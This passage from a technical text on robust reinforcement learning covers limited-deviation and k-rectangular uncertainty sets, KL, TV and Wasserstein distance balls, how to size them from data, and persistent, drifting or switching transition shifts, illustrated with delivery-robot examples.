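Another kind of link limits how many times the transitions can depart from a nominal model. The designer specifies a nominal kernel $\hat P$, a rectangular set of possible departures from it, and a number $K$. Nature may use a row other than the nominal one at most $K$ times during a run. This is known as the "lightning does not strike twice" model.

Suppose the robot must climb five ramps, and succeeds on each with probability 0.9 if the floor is clean and 0.5 if someone has just spilled a drink. The rectangular set allows a spill on every ramp, so the worst-case chance of completing the route is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. If at most one spill can occur, the worst case is $0.9^4\times0.5$, or about 0.33. With no spills, the chance is about 0.59.

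The ordinary Bellman update cannot enforce such a limit because it treats each state separately. The remedy is to add the number of deviations so far, $j$, to the state. For a row $p$ at the pair $(s,a)$, let

$$L(p,j)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',j)\bigr].$$

The update is then

$$v(s,j)=\max_a\min\Bigl\{L(\hat P(s,a),\,j),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{sa}}L(p,\,j+1)\Bigr\}\quad\text{for } j<K,$$

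$$v(s,K)=\max_a L(\hat P(s,a),\,K).$$

At each step, nature either uses the nominal row, which leaves the count unchanged, or deviates, which raises it by one. Once the count reaches $K$, nature can only use the nominal row. The enlarged problem has $K+1$ copies of every state, so allowing three deviations turns 1,000 states into 4,000, which is a modest increase.

The model suits brief, rare disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a spill that is soon wiped up. It is a poor fit for lasting changes because every use of a changed row counts toward $K$. If one ramp stays wet all day and the robot climbs it 40 times, the designer needs $K=40$. The resulting set also includes days with 40 separate accidents at the worst possible moments.

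A more basic objection is that the policy from this update depends on $j$, so the agent must know how many deviations have occurred. Grand-Clément points out that an agent normally sees only the state it reaches, not the probabilities that led there. It could recognise a deviation if it reached a state that the nominal kernel rules out, but most bad outcomes are possible under the nominal kernel too.

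Suppose $K=1$ and a robot has just crossed one ramp. It must choose between a second ramp, worth 10 if it gets up, and a lift worth 6. If the spill has already happened, the second ramp is worth 9 on average and the robot should take it. If the spill is still to come, the ramp's worst case is 5 and the lift is better. A slip on the first ramp doesn't prove that the spill has happened, since the robot slips there one time in ten on a clean floor. If the robot treats every slip as the spill, it will sometimes take the second ramp when the spill is still to come, and earn 5 in the worst case. If it always takes the lift, it gives up 3 on average whenever the spill has already happened.

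The count is realistic when the hardware reports the event, for example through a motor fault code or a door sensor. The agent would have to infer a wet floor or a gust of wind, so the computed guarantee may be too high in those cases.

### k-rectangular sets

Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised this idea in 2016. Their model covers runs of fixed length in which the agent visits each state at most once, so if a robot can return to the lobby, the model needs a separate copy of the lobby for each time step. Nature's choices at the visited states restrict its remaining choices at other states. An uncertainty set is *k-rectangular* if, for any group of states, the choices made at other states can leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for that group.

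An s-rectangular set has $k=1$ because choices at one state never restrict choices at another. A set with at most $K$ deviations has $k=K+1$, one for each possible number of deviations from 0 to $K$. The parcel from the previous section has $k=3$ because the load is either unknown, known to be light, or known to be heavy.

The solution again enlarges the state. Let $x$ be the set of possibilities that remain, $x_s$ the rows that it allows at $s$, and $x'$ what is left of $x$ after nature's choice at $s$. With no discounting, the update is

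$$v(s,x)=\max_a\min_{P(s)\in x_s}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+v(s',x')\bigr].$$

This corrects the mistake in the parcel example. Once nature has chosen the heavy load at the ramp, it must keep that load on the polished floor. The update therefore returns the true worst case of 0.665 instead of 0.49, and the robot no longer takes the lift.

The enlarged problem has at most $k$ times as many states, but $k$ can be large. If the designer lists $m$ possible worlds and every row identifies the world, $k$ is only $m+1$. If some worlds agree at some states, different observations may leave different subsets of worlds possible, and $k$ can reach $2^m-1$, which is 1,023 for ten worlds. If a load can take any value between 1 and 5 kilograms, there are generally infinitely many sets of possibilities, so no finite $k$ is enough unless the designer rounds the load to a few values. Grand-Clément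 adds that there is no known clear way to extend the model to runs without a fixed end.

The agent also has to observe more than a count. After each step, it sees nature's whole choice at that state, including the probabilities for actions it did not take. This does no harm on the parcel route, because the robot makes no decisions after it sets off, but it matters a great deal when the robot can act on the information.

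Suppose a robot climbs a ramp with probability 0.95 if its parcel is light and 0.90 if it is heavy, and a failed climb ends the run. At the top, it can leave through a spring-loaded door, which succeeds with probability 0.9 for a heavy parcel and 0.5 for a light one, or over a high step, which succeeds with probability 0.5 for a heavy parcel and 0.9 for a light one. The k-rectangular calculation assumes that the climb reveals the parcel's weight, so the robot always picks the better exit and is guaranteed a success probability of $0.90\times0.9=0.81$. In reality, reaching the top reveals very little about the weight. The robot's best strategy is then to choose an exit at random, slightly favouring the door, which guarantees about 0.65. With a scale in its cargo bay, the robot could pick the better exit each time, and the guarantee would again be 0.81.

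### General coupled sets

Some uncertainty sets have links that none of these models can express. One example is a single limit on how far the whole kernel can move from the nominal one, such as

$$\sum_{s,a,s'}\bigl|P(s,a,s')-\hat P(s,a,s')\bigr|\le\beta.$$

This limits how much can be wrong in the building as a whole. A ramp that stays wet uses up part of the limit only once, however often the robot climbs it, and no agent has to observe a count. Wang and Si report that Kumar and coauthors found a polynomial-time way to compute a policy's worst-case return under limits of this kind that measure distance as a sum of absolute differences.

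For less convenient sets, several groups use policy gradients, which change the policy's action probabilities in small steps that raise the worst-case return. Each step requires the worst kernel for the current policy, and finding that kernel is the NP-hard part of the problem. According to Wang and Si, the policy-gradient algorithms of Li and coauthors include a method that finds the worst case exactly in the limit but requires significant computation. Other work extends policy gradients to long-run average reward and to policies with general parameters, such as neural networks.

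A search that uses less compute may stop at a kernel that is bad but not the worst. It then overestimates the policy's worst-case return, which is dangerous because the policy can do worse in deployment than the estimate suggests. The rectangular extension can only underestimate that return, so a designer can compute both figures and compare them. If they are close, the links between states hardly matter for that policy, and if they are far apart, a better search is worth the extra compute.

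Wang and Si take a different approach. They consider robots and other systems that run indefinitely, and measure a policy by $g(\pi,P)$, its long-run average reward per step. Nature picks one kernel from an arbitrary coupled set and keeps it. Their main condition, called weak communication, means roughly that no early action can shut the agent out of good results for good. They prove that

$$\sup_{\pi}\inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}}g(\pi,P)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\max_{\pi}g(\pi,P).$$

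The right-hand side is what the agent could earn under the least favourable kernel if it knew that kernel from the start. In the long run, not knowing the kernel doesn't lower the agent's average reward. In the corridor example, the robot learns where the cart is and soon averages 0.5 per step, the same as a robot that knew from the start.

The proof uses regret, the difference between what the best policy for the true kernel would earn over $T$ steps and what the agent earns. A learning algorithm is robust-optimal if its expected regret under every kernel in the set stays below a single bound that grows more slowly than $T$, because its average regret per step then goes to zero. Existing algorithms achieve regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Such an algorithm need not use the uncertainty set, so the designer can get a policy that is optimal by this criterion without solving the max-min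 problem.

A learning agent performs worse early in the run, and because it keeps exploring, its total shortfall against the robust average can grow without limit even as its shortfall per step shrinks. Wang and Si propose a hybrid that works in stages of increasing length. In each stage, the agent starts with the best stationary policy for the worst kernel and runs a statistical test on the transitions it sees. If the transitions are inconsistent with that kernel, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. The expected total shortfall stays below a fixed bound however long the run lasts. The designer still has to supply the worst kernel, which means searching the whole coupled set for it.

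Weak communication is a demanding assumption for hardware. A robot that can wreck itself on a staircase it could have avoided violates the assumption, because it cannot try the stairs, learn that they are too steep and carry on. Wang and Si construct a case without weak communication in which every policy has regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

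## Distance balls and how large to make them

Any uncertainty set has to specify which rows of next-state probabilities are possible. Designers usually do this with a distance ball, which contains every row $p$ whose distance from a nominal row $\hat p$ is at most a radius $\rho$. If each state-action pair has a separate ball, the set is rectangular. Using a distance ball assumes that the deployment environment is close to the training environment, but what counts as close varies widely among the usual distances.

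### Four distances

*Total variation* (TV) is the share of probability that has to move to turn one row into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\bigl|p(s')-\hat p(s')\bigr|.$$

It runs from 0 to 1. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* and the *chi-squared divergence* measure changes relative to the nominal probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')},\qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2}{\hat p(s')}.$$

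With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. Neither quantity is symmetric, so it matters which row comes first. The *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far the probability moves. It is the cost of the cheapest plan for carrying one distribution over to the other,

$$W(p,\hat p)=\min_{\kappa}\sum_{x,y}\kappa(x,y)\,d(x,y),$$

where $\kappa(x,y)$ is the probability carried from $x$ to $y$, and $d$, the *ground metric*, is a distance between states that the designer chooses.

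Suppose the robot's chance of slipping on the lobby ramp rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The TV distance is 0.2, the KL divergence 0.154 nats and the chi-squared divergence 0.44. If the top and foot of the ramp are 5 metres apart, the Wasserstein distance is 1 metre. With only two outcomes, a designer can pick a radius for each distance that caps the slip probability at 0.3, so the choice of distance doesn't affect the worst case. It starts to matter when the robot can end up in more than two places.

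### Worst-case backups

The robust Bellman update needs the lowest average value over the ball. Let $v(s')$ be the value of arriving in $s'$, including the reward for the step. For KL, *duality* (rewriting a minimum as a maximum over other variables) reduces the problem to a search over one number, as *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) sets out:

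$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=\sup_{\alpha>0}\Bigl\{-\alpha\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\alpha}-\alpha\rho\Bigr\}.$$

If the best $\alpha$ is positive, the worst row is proportional to $\hat p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\alpha}$, which shifts probability smoothly from good outcomes to bad ones. If the top of the ramp is worth 10 and the foot is worth 0, a radius of 0.154 gives $\alpha\approx7.4$. The slip probability rises to 0.3, and the update returns 7.

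The Wasserstein version is

$$\min_{W(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{y}p(y)v(y)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\sum_{x}\hat p(x)\min_{y}\bigl[v(y)+\lambda\,d(x,y)\bigr]-\lambda\rho\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per metre. For each place $x$ where the nominal model puts the robot, the update searches for a place $y$ that is bad enough to outweigh the penalty for its distance from $x$. On the ramp, a radius of 1 metre gives $\lambda=2$, and the result is again 7. The search over $y$ makes this update slower than the KL one. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) treats a version of the problem in which the work bound for ordinary value iteration grows with the number of states to the power 4.5, so doubling the states multiplies the bound by about 23.

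For TV, nature takes a share $\rho$ of the probability away from the best outcomes and puts it on the worst state.

### Events the simulator never produces

A KL or chi-squared ball of any finite radius excludes events that the simulator never produces, because both divergences are infinite for any row that adds a next state outside the nominal support. For example, the worst row in a KL ball multiplies each nominal probability by a positive factor, so a next state with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero.

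Suppose the robot can also fall off the side of the ramp, which is worth $-100$, but the simulator models the ramp with walls. The KL update still returns 7. This is a serious gap in a set meant to model deployment shift, because simulators leave out many things that happen in buildings. KL balls are still commonly used for this purpose. *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust method for neural-network policies, is motivated by differences between training and deployment but uses a KL ball. *Robust $Q$-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) recommends a KL ball for designers who are confident about the support, though that confidence is easier to justify for a dice game than for a building.

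Swapping the two rows in the KL divergence can reverse the restriction. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a ball defined by $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ can add next states but never delete one. With a radius of 0.154, it lets nature put about 14% of the probability on any new state. A ball in the usual order, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$, can delete a next state of nominal probability $t$ once the radius reaches $-\log(1-t)$, and a chi-squared ball can do so at $t/(1-t)$. Deletion matters when the rare next state is a rescue, such as a passer-by freeing a stuck robot. If that happens one time in ten, a ball in the usual KL order can remove it with a radius of 0.105.

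A common repair is to give every next state a small nominal probability. Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, suggest this smoothing for sets that limit the ratio of new to old probabilities. With a KL ball, the result depends heavily on the nominal probability, which the designer chooses without measuring it. If the fall gets a nominal probability of one in a million, the 0.154 ball lets it rise to 1.75%. If it gets one in a thousand, the limit is about 5%.

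A TV ball can add any new state. With a radius of 0.2, nature moves that much probability from the top of the ramp to the fall, and the update returns $0.7\times10+0.1\times0-0.2\times100=-13$. But the same ball also allows the robot to drive at the ramp and end up in a fifth-floor stairwell, because TV distance depends only on how much probability moves, not where it goes. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, add that earlier theoretical work used a definition of TV that implicitly ruled out new next states. Two papers that both specify a TV ball may therefore use different sets.

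Lu and colleagues also show that an agent that learns only by trial and error in the training environment cannot learn the value of states it never reaches there. They construct problems in which every learning algorithm falls short of the best robust policy by a total that grows in proportion to the radius, the episode length and the number of episodes. Learning becomes feasible again if some state has a robust value of zero, an assumption by which the designer in effect specifies how bad the worst failure is. Rewards in their model are never negative, so no unseen state can be worse than that one, and the agent does not need to visit the unseen states.

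A Wasserstein ball also allows new next states, but moving probability to a state uses more of the ball's radius the farther away that state is. The fall off the side of the ramp is nearby, so moving probability to it uses little of the radius, while moving the same amount to the fifth-floor stairwell uses much more.

### A shift of 10 millimetres

Suppose the robot backs into a charging dock. In the nominal model, its next position along the approach has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=1$ mm. A new load moves the mean by $\mu=10$ mm and leaves the noise unchanged. For two such distributions,

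$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}=50\ \text{nats},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2\sigma}\right)-1\approx0.9999994,\qquad W=\mu=10\ \text{mm},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Now compare a lift that fails 10% of the time instead of 1%, leaving the robot 20 metres from where it should be.

| Shift | TV | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
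|---|---|---|---|---|
| New load, 10 mm offset | almost 1 | 50 | about $3\times10^{43}$ | 0.01 m |
| Lift fails 10% of the time, not 1% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 1.8 m |

The load is hundreds of times further from the nominal model than the lift fault is under KL divergence, but 180 times closer under Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein ranking is clearly the sensible one for most deliveries.

A ball large enough to contain the load also allows for far more than the centimetre of change the designer had in mind. With a KL radius of 50 nats, nature can make any event certain if its nominal probability is at least $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$. A TV radius of almost 1 admits nearly every distribution over the whole building.

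KL divergence also depends on how noisy the simulator is. If a better simulator halves the noise to 0.5 mm, the divergence for the same load is 200 nats, and with no noise it is infinite. Improving the simulator therefore increases its measured distance from the real world. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a similar example, in which the true world adds or subtracts one constant and the model adds or subtracts a different one. It concludes that Wasserstein distance best matches an intuitive sense of how good the model is.

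Dividing space into cells makes KL and TV more erratic. If the cells are 50 mm wide and the robot's nominal position is at the centre of one, the 10 mm offset leaves it in that cell and the KL divergence is practically zero. If the nominal position is 5 mm short of a boundary, the same load moves the robot into the next cell and the divergence is about 15 nats.

### Where Wasserstein distance misleads

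By contrast, *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) claims that Wasserstein distance suits geometric disturbances but fails to measure other kinds of shift, including a change of transition kernel. The claim about kernels is too broad, since the load changes the kernel in a purely geometric way. But the objection applies where a small physical change has a large effect.

Contact is the clearest case for a robot. Suppose the robot drives through a doorway with 5 mm to spare on each side. In the nominal model, it ends the step 300 mm further on. With the load's 10 mm sideways offset, it hits the frame and stops. The Wasserstein distance between the loaded and nominal outcomes is 10 mm in the open corridor but about 300 mm at the door. A ball with a radius of 10 mm at every state lets nature stop the robot at the frame with a probability of at most $10/300$, or about 3%,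 when the real probability is close to 1. A radius of 300 mm would include the crash, but it would also let nature move the robot by 300 mm in the open corridor.

The same difficulty arises when designers derive the radius from physical tolerances. Awad and colleagues model the next state as $f(s,a,\theta)$ plus noise with a fixed distribution, where $\theta$ contains quantities such as mass and friction. If $\theta$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and $f$ never changes more than $L$ times as fast as $\theta$, then the Wasserstein distance between the old and new next-state distributions is at most $L\varepsilon$. The designer can therefore set a radius without data from the new environment. But the same $L$ has to hold everywhere, so the doorway, where the next state is most sensitive to $\theta$, determines $L$ for the whole building. Where contact is abrupt, there may be no finite $L$.

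The ground metric can also be wrong. Two points on either side of a thin wall may be 100 mm apart in a straight line but 40 metres apart by the corridor. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) makes this objection to straight-line distance and proposes using the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. States also contain speeds and battery charges, so whoever defines the metric has to decide how many millimetres count the same as one percentage point of charge.

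Awad and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two states by the difference in their values. Moving probability between equally good places then adds no distance, while moving it across the edge of a staircase adds a lot. This is attractive for control, but the values depend on the world and the policy. A designer who uses values from the simulator has to correct for how far the differences between them are from the true differences in the new world. For example, if the simulator has never produced a broken wheel, its values may not reflect how bad one is.

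Finally, a Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance, so it allows rare long jumps. A 10 mm radius covers the effect of the load, but it also covers a 1% chance of landing a metre away, which the load would never cause.

### Sampling error and the radius

Theory rarely specifies how large to make the ball. The textbook treatment in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the radius as "prescribed". Designers who derive a radius usually take it from a confidence region. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of samples, a larger radius raises the confidence in the resulting error bound but loosens the bound.

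Such a region accounts only for estimation error, so it can stop including a real shift as the records grow. Suppose the robot has climbed the ramp ten times and slipped once. The standard 95% interval for the slip probability reaches 0.445, so it happens to include the robot's 30% slip probability on a damp floor. After 10,000 climbs and 1,000 slips, the interval runs from about 0.094 to 0.106 and no longer includes that probability.

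A designer can instead tune the radius on simulated shifts. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) does this in a small coordination game. Under a large shift, the average return was 0.037 for a policy trained with radius 0, 0.214 with radius 0.1 and 0.254 with radius 0.2, with diminishing gains after that and some loss in the nominal environment. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the best radius for a simulated one-legged robot grew with the disturbance. At the highest noise level, a radius of 1 was too small, but 20 or 50 restored performance. These experiments show that the radius matters, but the experimenters could identify a good one only because they chose the shift.

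### One hundred small errors

A confidence region can also have the wrong shape. Suppose the designer uses separate data to estimate the slip probability of each of the 100 ramps on a large site. Dividing each estimation error by its standard error gives $z_1,\dots,z_{100}$, which we treat as independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

One 95% region is a box that limits each error separately. If the designer splits the 5% risk equally among the 100 errors, the limit is 3.48 in either direction. Another is a ball that limits the total length:

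$$\sqrt{z_1^2+\cdots+z_{100}^2}\le 11.15.$$

The box is rectangular, but the ball links the ramps, because a large error at one ramp reduces the error allowed at the others. Wang and Si describe joint regions like the ball, which come from fitting the whole kernel at once, as a natural source of coupled sets.

The two regions differ most when every error has the same sign. This case matters for a robot whose return depends equally on all the ramps. In that direction, the box allows errors up to a length of $3.48\times\sqrt{100}=34.8$, while the ball allows only 11.15. The ball is the better set for sampling error, because the box makes the robot guard against one hundred independent errors all having the same sign, which almost never happens.

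Then it rains, and every slip probability rises by 3 standard errors. This shift has length $3\times\sqrt{100}=30$ and lies inside the box but far outside the ball. The box's guarantee still holds and the ball's does not, even though both regions had 95% confidence and came from the same data.

Linking states therefore helps only if the links in the set match the links in the world. The ball's links come from the independence of the sampling errors, whereas the changes caused by rain are strongly dependent on one another. But if one ramp loses its mat and its slip probability rises by 8 standard errors while the others stay the same, the ball contains the shift and the box does not.

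Enlarging the ball to a radius of 30 would cover the rain. It would also admit a single ramp that is off by 30 standard errors. A better set allows a shared shift $m$ on top of the sampling errors $e_i$:

$$z_i=m+e_i,\qquad |m|\le3,\qquad \sqrt{e_1^2+\cdots+e_{100}^2}\le11.15.$$

This set contains the shift caused by rain. If half the ramps get better and the other half get worse by the same amount, the set still allows a length of at most 11.15, while the box allows up to 34.8. The dry-weather records contain no information about rain, so the limit on $m$ has to come from knowledge of the weather.

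### Tighter sets from data

Recent work uses data more efficiently by building known structure into the set. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) splits the state into components and learns a separate uncertainty set for each component's next value. It uses either an interval for each probability or a ball that limits the total absolute change. With intervals at a 5% error level, a next value that never occurred in 1,000 trials can still have a probability of up to 0.0037. With no trials, the set includes every distribution.

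Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), use the fact that many transitions depend on the same few unknowns. In one of their examples, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable channels. At each position, the probability that a command gets through is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where the designer knows the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ but not the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The method first computes an ordinary confidence interval $[l,u]$ for each transition. Each interval then restricts the parameters through

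$$l\le v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2\le u,$$

and the parameters that satisfy all these conditions form a joint region. Solving for the best policy over that region directly is hard in general. The method therefore computes the smallest and largest value of each transition probability over the region and uses these as new, tighter intervals. The new set is rectangular, so robust value iteration works on it.

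Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 runs of each test problem and built sets at 99.9% confidence. They calculated the worst and best values each set allowed for the truly optimal policy. The table gives the gap between these two values as a multiple of the true value, for the smallest version of three problems. The first column already pools data from transitions with identical formulas.

| Problem | Separate intervals | Intervals tightened through shared parameters |
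|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Betting game | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Mars rover | 1.59 | 0.05 |

For the rover, replacing the separate intervals with the tightened ones raised the guaranteed success probability from 0 to 0.488 and increased the total time only from 92 to 115 seconds. In another comparison, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* found that sets built from intervals in this way were consistently tighter than ellipsoidal ones.

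If a channel degrades after training, however, the tight set may exclude the new reliability where the loose one would have included it. An empty region, where no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, is evidence that the assumed formulas are wrong. With fresh data from deployment, an empty region would suggest a kind of change that the parameters cannot describe, since a change within the formulas would only move the region.

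Awad and colleagues assume that the designer has a few transitions from the target environment and some *side information* about how it relates to the source environment, where training took place. This might be a limit on the distance between the two kernels or on the ratio of their probabilities. The method estimates the target kernel by finding the one that best fits the target data within those limits, then centres a TV ball on that estimate.

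Moving the centre can make the ball much smaller. In Awad and colleagues' version of the cart-and-pole problem, the two most likely next states have probabilities of about 0.10 and 0.40 in the source, and the target swaps them, so the TV distance between source and target is about 0.30. Awad and colleagues use a radius of 0.10 around their estimate. A comparable ball around the source needs a radius of 0.40, because it must also cover the shift of 0.30. Lu and colleagues show that if each step earns between 0 and 1, the robust values of any two states differ by at most $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius, because the worst-case transitions can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step. This limit is 10 with a radius of 0.10 but only 2.5 with a radius of 0.40, so the larger ball leaves the agent little reason to plan ahead.

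In the experiments, policies from the estimate-centred set did better in the target environment than policies from the enlarged source-centred set. Using known structure helped further. For example, when the kernel had four parameters per state-action pair and the source and target shared two of them, only two had to be estimated. The bound on the policy's shortfall grows with $\sqrt{d_0/n}$, where $d_0$ is the number of parameters left to estimate and $n$ is the number of target samples for each pair, so going from four parameters to two lowers the bound as much as doubling the target data.

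However, Awad and colleagues gave the method generous side information by setting the distance limits to the true distances between source and target. The most successful variant used a limit for each next state equal to the true probability ratio plus one. A designer in the field would have to guess these limits or estimate them from the same few samples. The radius was also 0.10 at every sample size, although an estimate from one or five transitions may well be further than that from the target. Someone must still run the robot in the new building before the method can produce a policy suited to that building.

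## Shifts that persist, drift or switch

A distance ball limits how far the transition kernel can move from the nominal model, but not when or how often it moves. That timing determines whether an agent can learn the shift. A robot has thousands of steps to adjust to a worn wheel, but a gust of wind is over before the robot has learned anything useful from it.

### Four patterns of change

Let $P_t$ be the kernel in force at step $t$. In a persistent shift, $P_t$ stays the same for the whole run, as when a parcel is heavier than expected. In a drift, $P_t$ changes a little at each step, as when a battery runs down. In a switch, a new kernel replaces the old one at some unknown step and then stays, as when a motor fails. Finally, $P_t$ may change arbitrarily within the uncertainty set from one step to the next.

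A fixed kernel is a special case of both drift, with zero speed, and switching, with the switch made before the run began. If nature can choose kernels freely from the set, it can reproduce any drift or switch within the set. Giving nature more freedom can therefore lower the best guarantee but never raise it, and free choice gives the lowest guarantee.

Letting the shift change freely at every step also adds an enormous number of possible histories. For example, a four-legged robot with 12 motors that makes 50 decisions a second for 20 seconds takes 1,000 steps. If at most one motor can fail and it never recovers, there are 12,001 possible histories, one for each motor and step at which it can fail, plus one with no failure. If any one motor or none can be out at each step, regardless of the step before, there are $13^{1000}$. In almost all of these, motors fail and recover dozens of times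 a second.

A designer can model the single failure by adding the robot's condition to its state. Let 0 mean healthy and $j$ mean that motor $j$ has failed, and let $P_j$ be the kernel after that failure. For any kernel $P$ and condition $c$, write

$$L(P,c)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',c)\bigr].$$

The update is then

$$v(s,j)=\max_a L(P_j,j),\qquad v(s,0)=\max_a\min\Bigl\{L(\hat P,0),\ \min_j L(P_j,j)\Bigr\}.$$

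This multiplies the number of states by 13, which is manageable. The limited-deviation sets described earlier would count every step after the failure as a new deviation. However, the resulting policy needs the identity of the failed motor as an input. If no fault code reports it, the robot has to infer it from how its body moves.

### A floor that is wet or dry

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop exactly in front of a hatch, and can brake early or late. On a wet floor it slides, so only early braking works. On a dry floor only late braking works. A round trip takes two steps, and the robot earns 1 on the second step if it stopped in the right place. This is the blocked-corridor problem from Grand-Clément in another form, so the values at $\gamma=0.9$ carry over. A robot that knows the floor earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)\approx4.74$, and one that tosses a coin on every trip is guaranteed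 half of that, 2.37. A robot that tosses the coin only once brakes correctly from the second trip on, since a failure tells it as much as a success does. Its return is

$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx4.29.$$

The 0.45 that separates this from full knowledge is the expected loss on the first trip.

If the floor can change before every trip, the best guarantee falls back to 2.37, the same as when someone could move the cart. A robot that assumes the floor is the same as on its last trip does far worse. If the floor alternates between wet and dry, it brakes for the previous trip's floor, so it fails on every trip after the first and earns only 0.45.

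| Floor | Worst case, coin toss on every trip | Worst case, brake for the last floor seen |
|---|---|---|
| Wet or dry, fixed | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Wet or dry, changes at most once | 2.37 | 3.56 |
| Wet or dry, may change before every trip | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| Any mixture of wet and dry, fixed | 2.37 | 2.37 |

In the last row, the designer also allows every intermediate floor, on which late braking works with a fixed probability $p$ and early braking with probability $1-p$. The worst case is $p=\tfrac12$. Either way of braking then works half the time, so the agent learns nothing useful from the outcomes, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. A floor with $p=\tfrac12$ behaves exactly like one redrawn by coin toss before each trip, so filling in the set for mathematical convenience also adds worlds that are, in effect, constantly changing.

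The two policies now have the same robust value, although the learner does better on every floor except the worst one. With $p=0.9$, the learner earns about 3.60, while the coin-tosser still earns 2.37. A solver that optimizes only the worst case could therefore return either policy. If a designer believes the floor is either wet or dry, it is better to keep the two cases separate, or at least to use average performance to choose between policies with equal worst-case guarantees.

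### What nature sees before it chooses

When the transition kernel can change at every step, the worst case depends on what the adversary sees before choosing the kernel. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary sees the agent's current state, a stationary policy has the same worst case under any closed uncertainty set as under that set's s-rectangular extension. If the adversary also sees the agent's action, the same result holds with the sa-rectangular extension instead.

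This is because nature chooses only the rows for the agent's current state at each step. When the robot is on the ramp, nature chooses the ramp's rows from some kernel in the set. When the robot reaches the polished floor, nature can choose the floor's rows from a different kernel, so a link between the ramp and the floor never restricts nature's choice. In the earlier parcel example, the rectangular calculation gave 0.49 because it let the parcel's weight change on the way. If people do add and remove parcels along the route, 0.49 can be the right answer.

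Memory doesn't help the agent in this setting. The robust Bellman update gives a value $v(s)$ for each state and a single stationary policy that guarantees these values. Whenever the agent is in state $s$, whatever happened before, that policy's next reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least $v(s)$ on average. Adding this up over the run shows that the policy earns at least the value of the starting state on average. But nature can respond in each state with the worst row for the action probabilities the agent is about to use, so even a policy with perfect memory can't guarantee more.

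Most algorithms for robust reinforcement learning solve this changing-kernel problem, even when the designer is worried about a persistent shift. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, argue that practical applications usually call for a kernel that stays fixed during a run. For stationary policies on rectangular sets, the two problems have the same solution. If the policy can use memory, the fixed-kernel problem can have a better solution, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

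Their method considers one fixed world at a time. It solves an ordinary MDP, searches for the world in which the resulting policy does worst, adds that world to a list and repeats. At each state it then takes the action with the best worst-case value over the listed worlds. In a small grid with three windy corridors, the chance of being blown back was $\alpha$, $\alpha^3$ or $\alpha^6$, depending on the corridor, with the same unknown $\alpha$ throughout. The method found the worst of 25 possible values of $\alpha$ after two rounds. But the policy still reacts only to the current state, so it cannot learn $\alpha$ from its first few steps.

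The other possibility is that nature has to choose before it sees the current state. This is a more natural model of the weather, since rain doesn't depend on whether the robot has reached a ramp. The restriction makes no difference for rectangular sets, but it can for linked sets. The links then still partly constrain nature, and it matters whether nature can change its choice over time. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, which we can call rooms A and B. The agent has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same room. One kernel sends it to room A from anywhere, and the other sends it to room B. With $\gamma=0.9$, every fixed mixture of the two gives a return of at least 4.99. If nature instead alternates between the kernels so that the agent changes rooms at every step, the return is 0.

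Varying the policy over time can also help here. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, nature's choice can't depend on which of two states the run starts in. The best stationary policy guarantees 0.30, while a policy that uses different action probabilities on the first step guarantees 0.3125. The gain is small, but no such gain is possible when nature's choice can depend on the state.

### Limits on the speed of change

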